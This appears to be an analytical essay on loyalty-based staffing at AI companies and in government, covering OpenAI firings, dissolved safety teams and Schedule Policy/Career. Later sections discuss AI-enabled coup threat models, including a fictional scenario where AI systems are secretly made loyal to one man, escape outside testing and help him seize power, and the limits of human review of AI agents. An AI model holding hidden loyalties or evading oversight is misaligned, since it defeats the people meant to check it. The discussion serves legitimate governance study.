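Outsiders still don't know what the three shared, which written rules applied at the time, what prompted the investigation, or how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. OpenAI probably has records that would answer most of these questions.

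| Question | Answer that would support OpenAI | Answer that would support the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What did Korbak send METR? | Secrets that METR did not need | Material that the investigation required |
| Did a written rule forbid it? | Yes, and staff knew about it | The company wrote or clarified the rule afterwards |
| Did managers know what Balesni was sharing? | No, or they had told him to stop | Yes, and they did not object |
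| What do the IT records on Wang show? | No request to remove her access, or many opened emails | A request, one opened email and a quick report |
| What happened to others who used Signal with outsiders? | OpenAI disciplined them too | Nothing |
| What started the investigation? | A security alert or a complaint about a document | A disagreement about METR's work or about monitoring |
| What access did outside evaluators get afterwards? | As much as Altman had promised | Much less |

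Some of the known facts support either side. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least part of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A description of how a company's systems fit together would be useful to a thief, but an investigator would also need it to understand how AI agents got out of a test environment. The disappearing messages are also ambiguous. They could have been used to hide a breach, but plenty of people use them out of habit, and the researchers can't use deleted messages to prove their innocence.

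The allegations that the three describe are quite different from one another. One concerns an inbox and another concerns conversations with an auditor, and Balesni defends his contacts with other companies. A joint plan to leak would more naturally have produced similar offenses. It is possible that OpenAI searched thoroughly and found something different on each of them. Suppose that an employee has 20 occasions a year to break a rule about sensitive information and a 5% chance of doing so each time. The chance of at least one violation in a year is then

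1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

On these made-up numbers, a thorough search would find that most of the staff had broken a rule. Proof that the three broke a rule would therefore not show why OpenAI investigated them. The reason may have been innocent, since someone investigating the leak to The Information would naturally begin with the people who knew most about monitoring. Nobody has confirmed that this happened.

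OpenAI also had good reasons to be nervous. It found the recording device in its San Francisco office around September 30, the same week it fired the researchers. Its main competitors would pay a lot for its methods, and an employee who decides alone what is sensitive can make an expensive mistake, even in good faith. Korbak and colleagues admit that the company was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it. They see this as a reason for leniency, but a cautious employer might have expected employees to ask before sharing anything.

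The timing does not look like that of a carefully planned purge. By Sudduth's logic, leaders should remove critics when the critics are weak and few people are watching. OpenAI acted in the week that California's attorney general sent it an investigative subpoena, soon after its agents had embarrassed it in public, and when outside evaluators were supposed to be getting more access. Leaders who only wanted to silence three people could have waited, although executives sometimes act in anger or misjudge the reaction.

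Whatever the motive, the firings could discourage the staff who remain. If a researcher's unvested shares are worth $3 million and answering an auditor's question carries a 1% chance of losing them, the answer costs the researcher $30,000 on average, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Staying silent is easier, especially when employees can't tell what is allowed. In their letter, the three ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside groups, which would help even if every allegation against the three were true. They also ask it to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, and to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors by late October.

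### Earlier dismissals over leaks and protests

OpenAI had previously fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner, the ally in the title, had worked on the safety team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and later wrote *Situational Awareness*.

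On the Dwarkesh Podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had sent a brainstorming document about safety and security to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He had also sent board members a memo arguing that OpenAI's protection against foreign spies was far too weak, and he said the company told him the memo was a major reason for firing him. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal and disputed other parts of his account.

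According to Aschenbrenner, a company lawyer also asked him what he thought about security and government involvement in AI, what he had done during the board crisis, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return. If his account is accurate, this is the closest known case of loyalty screening at a frontier AI developer. Investigators have a legitimate reason to ask a suspected leaker about his contacts, but it is less clear why they would need his opinion on government policy.

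Aschenbrenner's case resembles Balesni's, since both men say they removed the sensitive parts of a document before sharing it. It also weakens the argument that the three employees' conduct was normal until the month they lost their jobs, because anyone who remembered his firing in 2024 had reason to think OpenAI might fire people for sending even edited documents to outside researchers. A critic of the company would reply that it fired Aschenbrenner to deter others.

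OpenAI could also influence what people said after they left. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. The company could also exclude former employees from the share sales that were their only real chance to turn that equity into cash. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

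Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such terms. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises not to disparage the company. Companies often ask for such a promise in exchange for severance pay, but OpenAI was threatening to take back equity that people had already earned.

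Terms like these make it much more expensive for researchers to explain why they resigned, so colleagues who might have followed may never hear the reason. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that such agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories offered few details about what they had seen. They may have had little to tell, or the agreements may have kept them from saying more.

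Google and Microsoft have fired larger numbers of people, mostly over protests. On April 16, 2024, Google employees occupied offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day, and about 50 in all by the organizers' count. The company said it had confirmed that everyone it fired took part in disruptive activity, but the organizers said some had only been standing nearby.

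In April 2025, Microsoft fired an engineer who had interrupted its 50th anniversary event to protest against its work for Israel's military. In August it fired four more people after protests at its headquarters, including two who had joined a sit-in in the office of its president, Brad Smith. A month later, Microsoft cut off a unit of Israel's defense ministry from some of its cloud and AI services after its own review found evidence to support part of an investigation by The Guardian into the mass surveillance of Palestinian phone calls. This met part of the protesters' demands, although the newspaper's investigation probably influenced the decision more than the protests did.

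In most of these cases, what the employees did is clear. Few employers would tolerate people occupying an executive's office, whatever the cause, so these firings are weak evidence that Google or Microsoft selects staff for their opinions. The main doubt is about the people who say they were only nearby. If Google did fire bystanders, it taught other employees to stay away from any protest, which went beyond what it needed to do to keep its offices open.

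### Dissolving teams

Companies can weaken a group of critics without firing any of them. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its work across its other research, Silicon Republic reported.

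Altman and Greg Brockman defended the company in a joint note, writing that making a new technology safe for the first time isn't easy (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Within weeks, OpenAI announced a new safety committee that Altman would help lead. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) described the committee as having the same responsibilities as the old team. The change moved responsibility from two people who had voted against Altman or criticized his priorities to a group that included him. It also brought safety directly before board members, which a research team could not do.

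Miles Brundage, whose AGI Readiness team had advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, left that October. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) counted him as one of a series of safety experts to leave. Brundage said that he wanted to be more independent and freer to publish. OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its members elsewhere. In February 2026 it also disbanded Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people who explained the company's mission to staff and the public, and moved its members to other roles. OpenAI called this a routine reorganization. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became the company's chief futurist.

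OpenAI has a serious reason for spreading safety researchers across teams. A separate safety team can easily become the only people who think about safety, and engineers may learn about its objections too late to change anything. Sitting with the engineers lets a researcher influence a model while they are still building it. But a researcher who works alone among people with a deadline has nobody nearby to confirm a worry, and cannot easily tell how many others share it.

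For a leader who expects resistance, breaking up a team works much like the reshuffles in Baturo and Olar's study, and denying it computing power resembles the limit that the ruler in McMahon and Slantchev's paper puts on an able general. These resemblances don't prove intent, because a company that simply thought the work less urgent would have done the same things. Comparing the number of people and the amount of computing power devoted to safety before and after each reorganization would be more informative, but OpenAI does not publish those figures.

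Many people left OpenAI voluntarily. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks were gone by August 2024. He suspected that most of them thought, as he did, that the company was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence and not ready for the consequences. He also described a chilling effect on publishing research about the risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish. He was a critic who had already left, and he could not speak for everyone. Still, OpenAI lost many more people through voluntary departures than through the two firings that spring. Voluntary departures had also outnumbered firings at the University of California during the oath dispute.

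### Dissent that companies accepted

In July 2026, 1,171 people, including senior leaders, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition about the speed of frontier AI development. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signers from OpenAI, about a third of the total, and credit Wang with coining the term "pacing".

The petition is evidence that OpenAI has not been trying to get rid of everyone who worries about the speed of progress. The company had a public list of nearly 400 such employees and, as far as outsiders know, did not act on it. But signing was not very risky once senior people had signed, and some employees may have felt expected to. Because OpenAI's leaders shared the signers' opinion, its tolerance of them is weak evidence of how it would treat employees whose opinions its leaders reject.

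In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google employees and a smaller group at OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse the same demands. Altman said he shared Anthropic's limits, but OpenAI almost immediately signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. After criticism from inside and outside the company, he conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added clearer language against domestic surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the agreement.

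In April, about 600 Google employees, many at Google DeepMind, wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse classified military work. Google tolerated the letter but made a classified agreement with the Pentagon anyway.

Google's staff had been much more successful in 2018, when about 4,000 signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

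Fewer Google employees objected in 2026 than in 2018. The 4,000 signers in 2018 were nearly 5% of about 85,000 employees, while the 600 in 2026 were roughly 0.3% of about 190,000. An employee willing to sign only after 2% of colleagues had done so would have signed in 2018 but not in 2026. Employees also had more reason to be careful, because Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023 and fired the Nimbus protesters in 2024. The fall in numbers may therefore reflect fear as well as a real change of opinion. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and rivalry with China have made military work more respectable among engineers than it was in 2018.

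By 2026 Google also had more to lose by refusing military work. Maven was worth perhaps $15 million at first, a trivial sum for Google, but military AI had since become a much larger business, and OpenAI and xAI were ready to do the work. The Pentagon had also responded to Anthropic's refusal by labeling it a supply-chain risk, a step meant to keep its products out of military contracts. A chief executive who gave in to his staff could now expect similar treatment, whereas in 2018 he risked at most some criticism in Washington.

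Google's staff had also lost a practical way to block classified work. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", which separates a customer's computers from the public network and which Google needed for classified contracts. Managers postponed the project. By 2026 Google had such a system, so employees could not stop a deal by refusing to build one. Employees without clearances also can't see how the military uses a model on a classified network, which makes it hard for them to know when to object. In February 2025 Google had removed the promise about weapons from its principles, so the 2026 signers could no longer accuse it of breaking its own rule.

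The consequences of refusing and the loss of that bottleneck probably explain more than the number of signatures. Nine people with a skill the company needed immediately had more influence over classified work than most of the thousands who signed. If this explanation is right, leaders who want to protect themselves from their staff may gain more by building the disputed tools early than by identifying who objects to them.

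### How closely these cases match the earlier research

Some of the methods from politics appear at AI companies, mostly in mild forms. OpenAI has removed a few well-connected people, broken up teams, used equity to discourage criticism and asked to look at employees' phones. If Aschenbrenner is right, it has also asked at least one person about loyalty. There is no good evidence of a mass purge, a loyalty oath, or a policy of hiring less able people because they are more obedient. None of these companies seems to have replaced its critics with its own faction, as the Baath Party did in the Iraqi army.

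Outsiders learned about OpenAI's problems partly through Korbak, so a worried leader would notice his position. Granovetter's crowd example shows why removing one such person could matter more than removing several louder ones. But the people with the most outside contacts also have the most chances to break a confidentiality rule, so even a company that enforced its rules with perfect fairness would fire them more often than their colleagues.

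News coverage may make the pattern look stronger than it is. Suppose a large company fires 100 people a year for mishandling information, and 5 of them are known critics. If journalists hear about 80% of the firings of critics but only 2% of the others, they will report on about 4 critics and 2 other people. Critics would then make up two thirds of the reported cases but only 5% of the firings. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real bias, since few reporters would write about an unknown accountant who emailed a file to the wrong address. OpenAI also gets more attention than most of its competitors, so a longer list of incidents there does not prove that it treats dissenters worse.

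News coverage can also miss cases. People who leave with a settlement and a promise of silence never appear in it, and neither do people who give up on a complaint after seeing what happened to a colleague. Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances, but this is hard to check because those who might confirm it have reason to keep quiet.

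Voluntary departures are the hardest to judge. A researcher may leave because the company ignored a warning, because Anthropic offered more money, or for both reasons. In each case, fewer people remain who would object, but a resignation is not a purge, even when it suits the leadership. Comparing the departure rates of safety researchers and other researchers of the same seniority would show whether something unusual is happening. Companies have those figures in their personnel records, but none of the large AI developers publishes them.

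## Replacing staff with AI systems

When researchers leave an AI company, it normally has to hire replacements, and some of them will object to the same things. If AI systems can do the work, the leadership can leave the posts empty. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a leader could eventually replace almost everyone with AI systems loyal only to that leader, and would then need nobody's agreement.

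### The replacement argument

Leaders depend on other people to carry out their work, which spreads power through society. AI could end that dependence if it became good enough at the work. Davidson and his co-authors have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, persuasion, public administration, hacking and weapons development, as well as robots for physical work. They estimate that by 2030 an AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Nobody knows whether AI will be that efficient by then, but the argument holds even if the estimate is far too high, because a millionth of the lower figure is still 5,000 workers, enough to replace a large research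 organization.

Leaders with no plan to seize power would have ordinary reasons to replace staff with AI systems. Companies and armies compete with rivals, and governments want cheaper or better services. Some heads of government might also hope that AI systems would be more obedient than officials.

The claim that the AI systems would obey one person is the hardest part of the argument to establish. Forethought expects strong pressure to make them follow laws, rules and ethical norms, especially in armies and governments. But a president or chief executive benefits from obedient systems and often has the authority to demand them. Much of that authority is legitimate, so a useful system has to follow most of a leader's instructions, and it is hard to specify which ones it should refuse. In a war or a pandemic, a government may also deploy systems before anyone has examined them properly.

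In one of Forethought's examples, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers argue successfully that these would harm productivity. The system will later carry out legal but unethical instructions that the engineers might have refused.

If AI systems do all the work and obey one person, a strike cannot stop the work. Davidson told AXRP that such systems would carry out a head of state's instructions with "far fewer qualms" than human officials.

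Forethought adds that a leader could later replace even close allies with AI systems. This may make the plan harder to carry out, because the leader would need many such allies until the systems were ready. Allies who expect to be replaced may act against the leader first, like the officials in Baturo and Olar's argument.

### Project Prometheus

Forethought illustrates the danger with a fictional scenario. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development into one program, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Dr. Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project has a system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, until he is giving orders directly to the machines instead of working with dozens of teams. Fearing that the Pentagon will weaponize the technology, he makes later systems secretly loyal to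 himself, and outside testers don't detect this before the military deploys the systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

The scenario leaves out most of what people would do to stop Reeves. No researcher leaks anything, no committee asks why the staff is shrinking, and the president does not replace him in time. The slow replacement of the researchers is easier to believe, because Reeves does not seem to be planning a coup when he begins and each replacement would look like a normal gain in efficiency. The researchers therefore have little to object to while the project still needs them, and they are gone by the time he gives an order worth refusing.

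Collective refusal becomes harder well before the last researcher leaves. For example, someone who would refuse only after 30 colleagues had refused will never do so on a staff of 20.

By Sudduth's logic, researchers who expect this have a reason to demand protections while the company still depends on them. A leader who understood the same logic would avoid provoking them until the company no longer depended on them.

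### The hiring example with AI tools

AI can also change whom a leader hires long before it replaces all staff. In the hiring example, the loyal candidate had a 2% chance of refusing and the able one had a 20% chance. The leader preferred the loyal candidate only if the loss from a refusal would exceed about 118.

Suppose that AI tools raise the loyal candidate's output from 60 to 90 and do nothing for the able one. Their values to the leader become:

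- able: 100 × 0.8 − 0.2L = 80 − 0.2L
- loyal: 90 × 0.98 − 0.02L = 88.2 − 0.02L

The leader now prefers the loyal candidate at any L, because that candidate is worth more even when a refusal does the leader no harm (L = 0), and the advantage grows as L rises. The tools only need to raise the loyal candidate's output above about 82 (80 / 0.98), rather than to 90, for this to hold.

The result depends on the tools helping the weaker candidate much more than the stronger one. If they help both, the trade-off remains.

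| Effect of AI tools | Able candidate's output | Loyal candidate's output | Loss above which the leader prefers the loyal candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 118 |
| Help only the loyal candidate | 100 | 90 | 0 (always prefers the loyal one) |
| Add 30 to each | 130 | 90 | 88 |
| Raise each by half | 150 | 90 | 177 |

AI could favor hiring for loyalty in routine posts and for ability in research. Tools that write code probably help most with tasks that weaker programmers used to do badly, which makes it easier to hire loyal people with less skill. But when the main job is to decide what to build and to notice mistakes in the AI's work, good judgment may matter more than it did, making loyalty hiring less attractive than before.

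### Fewer people to screen or remove

A leader who needs fewer people can be much choosier about them. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000.

Suppose a leader has 1,000 researchers, 20% of whom would refuse a certain order, and gives them the more accurate of the two loyalty tests compared earlier. About 712 pass, including 40 who would refuse. The results are of little use to a leader who needs all 1,000, but one who needs only 50 can choose them from the 712 and expect fewer than three who would refuse. Fifty people are also few enough to know personally. With so few people needed, the shortage of trusted people that Saddam Hussein faced would matter much less.

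A leader may not have to remove anybody, because ordinary attrition can have the same effect as a purge. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees would refuse an order. They are unhappy, so 30% of them leave each year, compared with 10% of the other 800. If AI takes over the work of everyone who leaves, about 506 people remain after five years, and only 34 of them (6.6%, down from 20%) would refuse. If the company instead had to hire a person to replace everyone who left, and 20% of the new hires would refuse, about 104 of its 1,000 employees would still refuse after five years. If it takes a tenth of the staff to start a wider refusal, only the company that hired people would still have enough refusers to start one.

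A company that replaces staff with AI systems may only want to save on salaries, and nobody has a dismissal to challenge. Its leaders can still influence who leaves by choosing which jobs to automate. If they automate safety testing before sales, the company loses the employees most likely to find problems, and they can truthfully say that AI systems now do those employees' work.

A partly automated company may, however, depend more heavily on the few people it still needs. By June 2026, human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic because Claude produced code faster than people could check it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the steps that haven't been sped up limit the whole process. If review used to take 10% of the time and everything else became instant, the work could go at most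 ten times faster. The company would also stop if the reviewers stopped working, so a small group of them could have as much power as the nine Google engineers who refused to build the air gap, and a leader would want to screen them with particular care.

### How far automation has gone

As it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). It also reported that each engineer added over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

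Measuring AI's work by the amount of code overstates how much of it is useful. In a July note, METR (2026) suggested that AI code might be more than twice as long as human code for the same purpose. People also use AI to write low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, which might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. For example, halving 45 units of code to adjust for length leaves 22.5. If 20 of those are low-stakes code worth a tenth of the normal value, the total is worth 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 units, which would still be a very large gain for one engineer.

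Anthropic has also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from close to zero in February. Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction, still under human supervision. Claude collaborated on about 90% of the work, which means it did large parts under close human direction. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company. Wheatley (2026) writes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the shift from collaborating to leading matters because the AI then makes more of the important decisions, such as which direction research should take.

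An outside assessment supports the general picture. Over 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative.

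Google has reported less change. In October 2026, its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is compatible with Anthropic's 90%, because an AI system can write every line of a change that a person planned and corrected. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing newer work than the report covered, or using a looser standard.

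AI can't yet replace a whole employee in every kind of job. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of the six leading models it tried on its own staff's tasks met its standard for employees. The gap may close soon. Benjamin Todd, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of data from one company is little to base such a forecast on, but Todd says other methods give similar dates.

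### Could staff still block a decision?

None of these figures measures what would happen if the staff refused. Somebody has to set goals, approve changes and hold the passwords, and a count of who wrote the code leaves out those jobs. If Anthropic's engineers protested by refusing to direct and review Claude's work, Claude's 90% share of the code would be of little use to leaders who had no one else to do those jobs.

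Google's figure has the opposite problem. It could mean that 88% of changes would fail without human help, or that engineers stay involved for other reasons, perhaps by choice or because company rules require it. The difference matters because a leader can quickly change a rule but can't order an AI system to become more capable. The figure also doesn't show how many engineers are involved. If one engineer can steer 100 changes a day, a few loyal engineers could steer hundreds.

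Averages are also a poor guide to whether AI could carry out a particular order. A leader who wants one disputed thing done, such as removing a safeguard, needs AI that can do that task, even if it can't do the rest of the company's research. But a leader who faces a mass resignation has to replace nearly all of the staff's work at once.

Partial automation can help a leader wait out a strike. OpenAI's board could not hold out against its staff in November 2023. A board whose AI systems could keep the products running and do a quarter of the research might hold out for months, while strikers lost pay and began to doubt each other. It might still lose its investors.

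*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other things, how a company's research spending is split between capital, such as computers, and people. A falling share for people would be a warning that they were becoming easier to replace, but it would not show whether the company still depended on a handful of reviewers. A better measure would be how long the company could keep its main work going without its staff, and which jobs would stop first.

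### AI systems that refuse

A leader who replaced staff with AI systems might still meet refusals, because developers can train these systems to follow the law and ethical rules. In some ways the systems would be harder to pressure than people, since they have no visas, mortgages or unvested shares for a leader to threaten.

In the hiring formula, suppose that an AI system produces 300 but has a 30% chance of refusing an unlawful order. Its value to the leader is 210 − 0.3L, where L is the loss from a refusal. The loyal employee with AI tools is worth 88.2 − 0.02L, so the leader prefers the AI system unless L exceeds about 435 (121.8 / 0.28). Such a leader would use AI for ordinary work but still need loyal people for the worst orders. If the AI system had only a 2% chance of refusing, it would be worth 294 − 0.02L, and the leader would prefer it to the employee at any L.

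A developer can partly decide how likely an AI system is to refuse an order, whereas a leader can only guess how likely a person is to refuse. Leaders who control the AI system's training may not need loyalty screening at all.

Copies of one AI system may also all obey or all refuse an order together. If an order needs ten people who decide independently, each with a 20% chance of refusing, all ten obey only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If ten AI copies have the same 20% chance of refusing but all decide alike, they all obey 80% of the time. The true gap is probably smaller, because real employees influence each other and copies can respond differently to different instructions, but a varied staff is still more likely to include someone who objects.

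Training an AI system not to break the law doesn't prepare it to refuse orders that are legal but wrong, and it may lack the context to recognize an illegal order. A leader may also use a different version of the model from the public one. Forethought notes that employees have access to "helpful-only" models with few safeguards, and that a chief executive could demand unrestricted access on the grounds that it would make them more productive.

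A refusal may not be enough in a crisis, because Davidson's plotter only needs most of an army to stand aside. An AI system that silently declines an order is standing aside, whereas a human employee might warn the board or a journalist. Developers could train AI systems to raise the alarm too, but a system that sees only part of a situation might accuse innocent people.

For now, leaders who want an AI system to stop refusing orders need engineers to retrain it, and the engineers can refuse. Human and AI refusals therefore protect each other. This protection will weaken once AI systems can do the retraining, which is one reason it matters which jobs a company automates first.

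### Trusting machines that nobody else can check

A self-interested leader has good reason to keep the people who check AI systems, because without them the leader has to trust what the systems report about themselves. According to Huamani, Anthropic argued that models that speed up their own development could make AI harder for people to understand or control. Forethought warns that a plotter might unknowingly rely on AI systems with their own goals, and that these systems could take power from the plotter after the coup succeeds.

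A ruler who replaces staff with AI systems may not be able to tell whether their advice is honest, much as the ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model can't tell whether a skilled adviser is lying. Dictators can ask a second human adviser, but if every adviser is a copy of the same AI system, the second opinion may repeat the first one's error or deception.

A leader could keep a small group of loyal reviewers, but they could check only a small fraction of what the AI systems did. Suppose that each of 30,000 agents takes 100 actions a day, and that 50 reviewers can each examine 200. The reviewers would see 10,000 of 3 million actions, or one in 300, and other AI systems would have to select which ones. The reviewers would also have to be very skilled and willing to deliver bad news, so the leader would again face a trade-off between loyalty and competence, in the posts where mistakes do the most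 harm.

This is a strong reason for a careful leader not to automate everything, but a leader in a race may accept the risk or not notice it. People come to trust AI systems that have behaved well for a year, whether or not that trust is deserved, and checkers who find nothing begin to look like a waste of money.

### Suppliers, customers and states

Even a company without employees would need chips, electricity, money and customers. According to Epoch AI, AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply. A supplier that disliked a customer could therefore easily sell to another. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) describes Anthropic's enormous infrastructure commitments and the volatility of its large customers as risks to the company's stability. Governments can intervene more quickly, as the Commerce Department did with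 Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Suppliers and customers limit a leader in different ways from employees. They mostly care about payment and whether the product works, and they may never learn of an order that a researcher would have refused. They often learn of misconduct from an employee. A leader with fewer employees therefore faces fewer people who can refuse an order or report misconduct, unless outside inspectors or other rules make up for the loss.

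Outside pressure is probably weakest in a state project like Prometheus. It would have no paying customers to lose, the government could order suppliers to deliver, and secrecy laws would hide its work from most outsiders. Other parts of the state, such as courts, legislators and the army, could still intervene as long as people ran them. Forethought's larger worry is that governments would automate these institutions too.

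## Rules that make loyalty-based reshaping harder

As long as people run legislatures, courts and company boards, they can limit how a leader chooses and removes staff. The oldest of these limits protect government employees. Employees of AI companies have much weaker protection, and several of the rules that would help them most are still proposals.

### Civil-service tenure

In the nineteenth century, a new US president could dismiss most federal employees and give their jobs to supporters. Congress began to change this in 1883, two years after a disappointed office seeker shot President James Garfield. Most career employees now get tenure after an initial period. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that an agency must give tenured employees notice before removing them, and that they can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. A separate agency,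 the Office of Special Counsel, investigates retaliation against whistleblowers.

Tenure mainly protects against purges, because suspected future disloyalty is not a legal ground for dismissal. It protects less against the other tools, since a manager can still transfer a tenured official, suspend a clearance or abolish a whole office. Tenure does nothing for applicants, who have to rely on the Constitution. After the court blocked the essay question about Trump's executive orders, OPM replaced it and told agencies to ignore the answers already submitted, according to AFGE, one of the unions that sued.

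The case against tenure is that it protects officials from voters as well as from bad bosses. If a president wins an election on a policy and career officials quietly stall it, voters can't remove those officials. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, an executive order of June 3, 2026, makes this argument. It adds that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove a seriously poor performer. These figures measure beliefs, and some supervisors may never have tried to remove anyone, but managers who expect to fail probably won't try.

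OPM's director, Scott Kupor, says that officials may hold any political views as long as they carry out lawful orders, but officials and their bosses sometimes disagree about what is lawful. For example, an agency head might fire an official who refuses to hand over personal data because she thinks a privacy law forbids it. If she has tenure, she can put her case to a board outside the agency, but otherwise the agency head's reading of the law usually prevails.

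### Schedule Policy/Career in late 2026

The June order took tenure away from nearly 8,000 senior career posts by moving them into a category called Schedule Policy/Career. Trump created the category in October 2020 as Schedule F. President Biden revoked it, and Trump revived it on his first day back in office. About 97% of the posts are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale, according to *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers* (Bogardus, 2026).

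Officials in these posts can no longer appeal a dismissal to the board or take a retaliation complaint to the Office of Special Counsel. Each agency will hear such complaints itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*. OPM (2026) gave agencies a model policy against retaliation and political discrimination. But an official who accuses the head of an agency of wrongdoing would have to ask that same agency for protection. POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, proposes in *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* that these officials be able to go straight to federal court and request a jury trial.

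Kupor says the category involves no loyalty tests and is not a tool for mass layoffs. Its size so far supports the claim about layoffs, since OPM had earlier estimated that about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the workforce, could qualify. But these are senior jobs, where one refusal can stop a policy, and the number may grow. In June a senior official said no more posts were coming, though Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* that the department was looking for more by August. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's definition of a policy job includes people who view or circulate unpublished proposals, which covers many office workers in Washington.

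Several lawsuits challenge the change. In one, *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*, the government asked the court in August to dismiss the case, and by the end of October the court had not ruled on whether the category is legal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. Seven affected people gave statements, and the plaintiffs asked the court to let them use pseudonyms. The request suggests that at least some of the seven fear for their jobs, although lawyers often make such requests as a precaution.

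A separate challenge to everyone else's tenure failed in October 2026, when Judge Jesse Furman rejected the argument that the president's constitutional powers let him fire protected employees regardless of civil service law. Accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system, he wrote, as quoted by Wagner (2026) in *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*. The ruling probably won't help the 8,000, because the order that moved them relies on an exception Congress wrote into the law.

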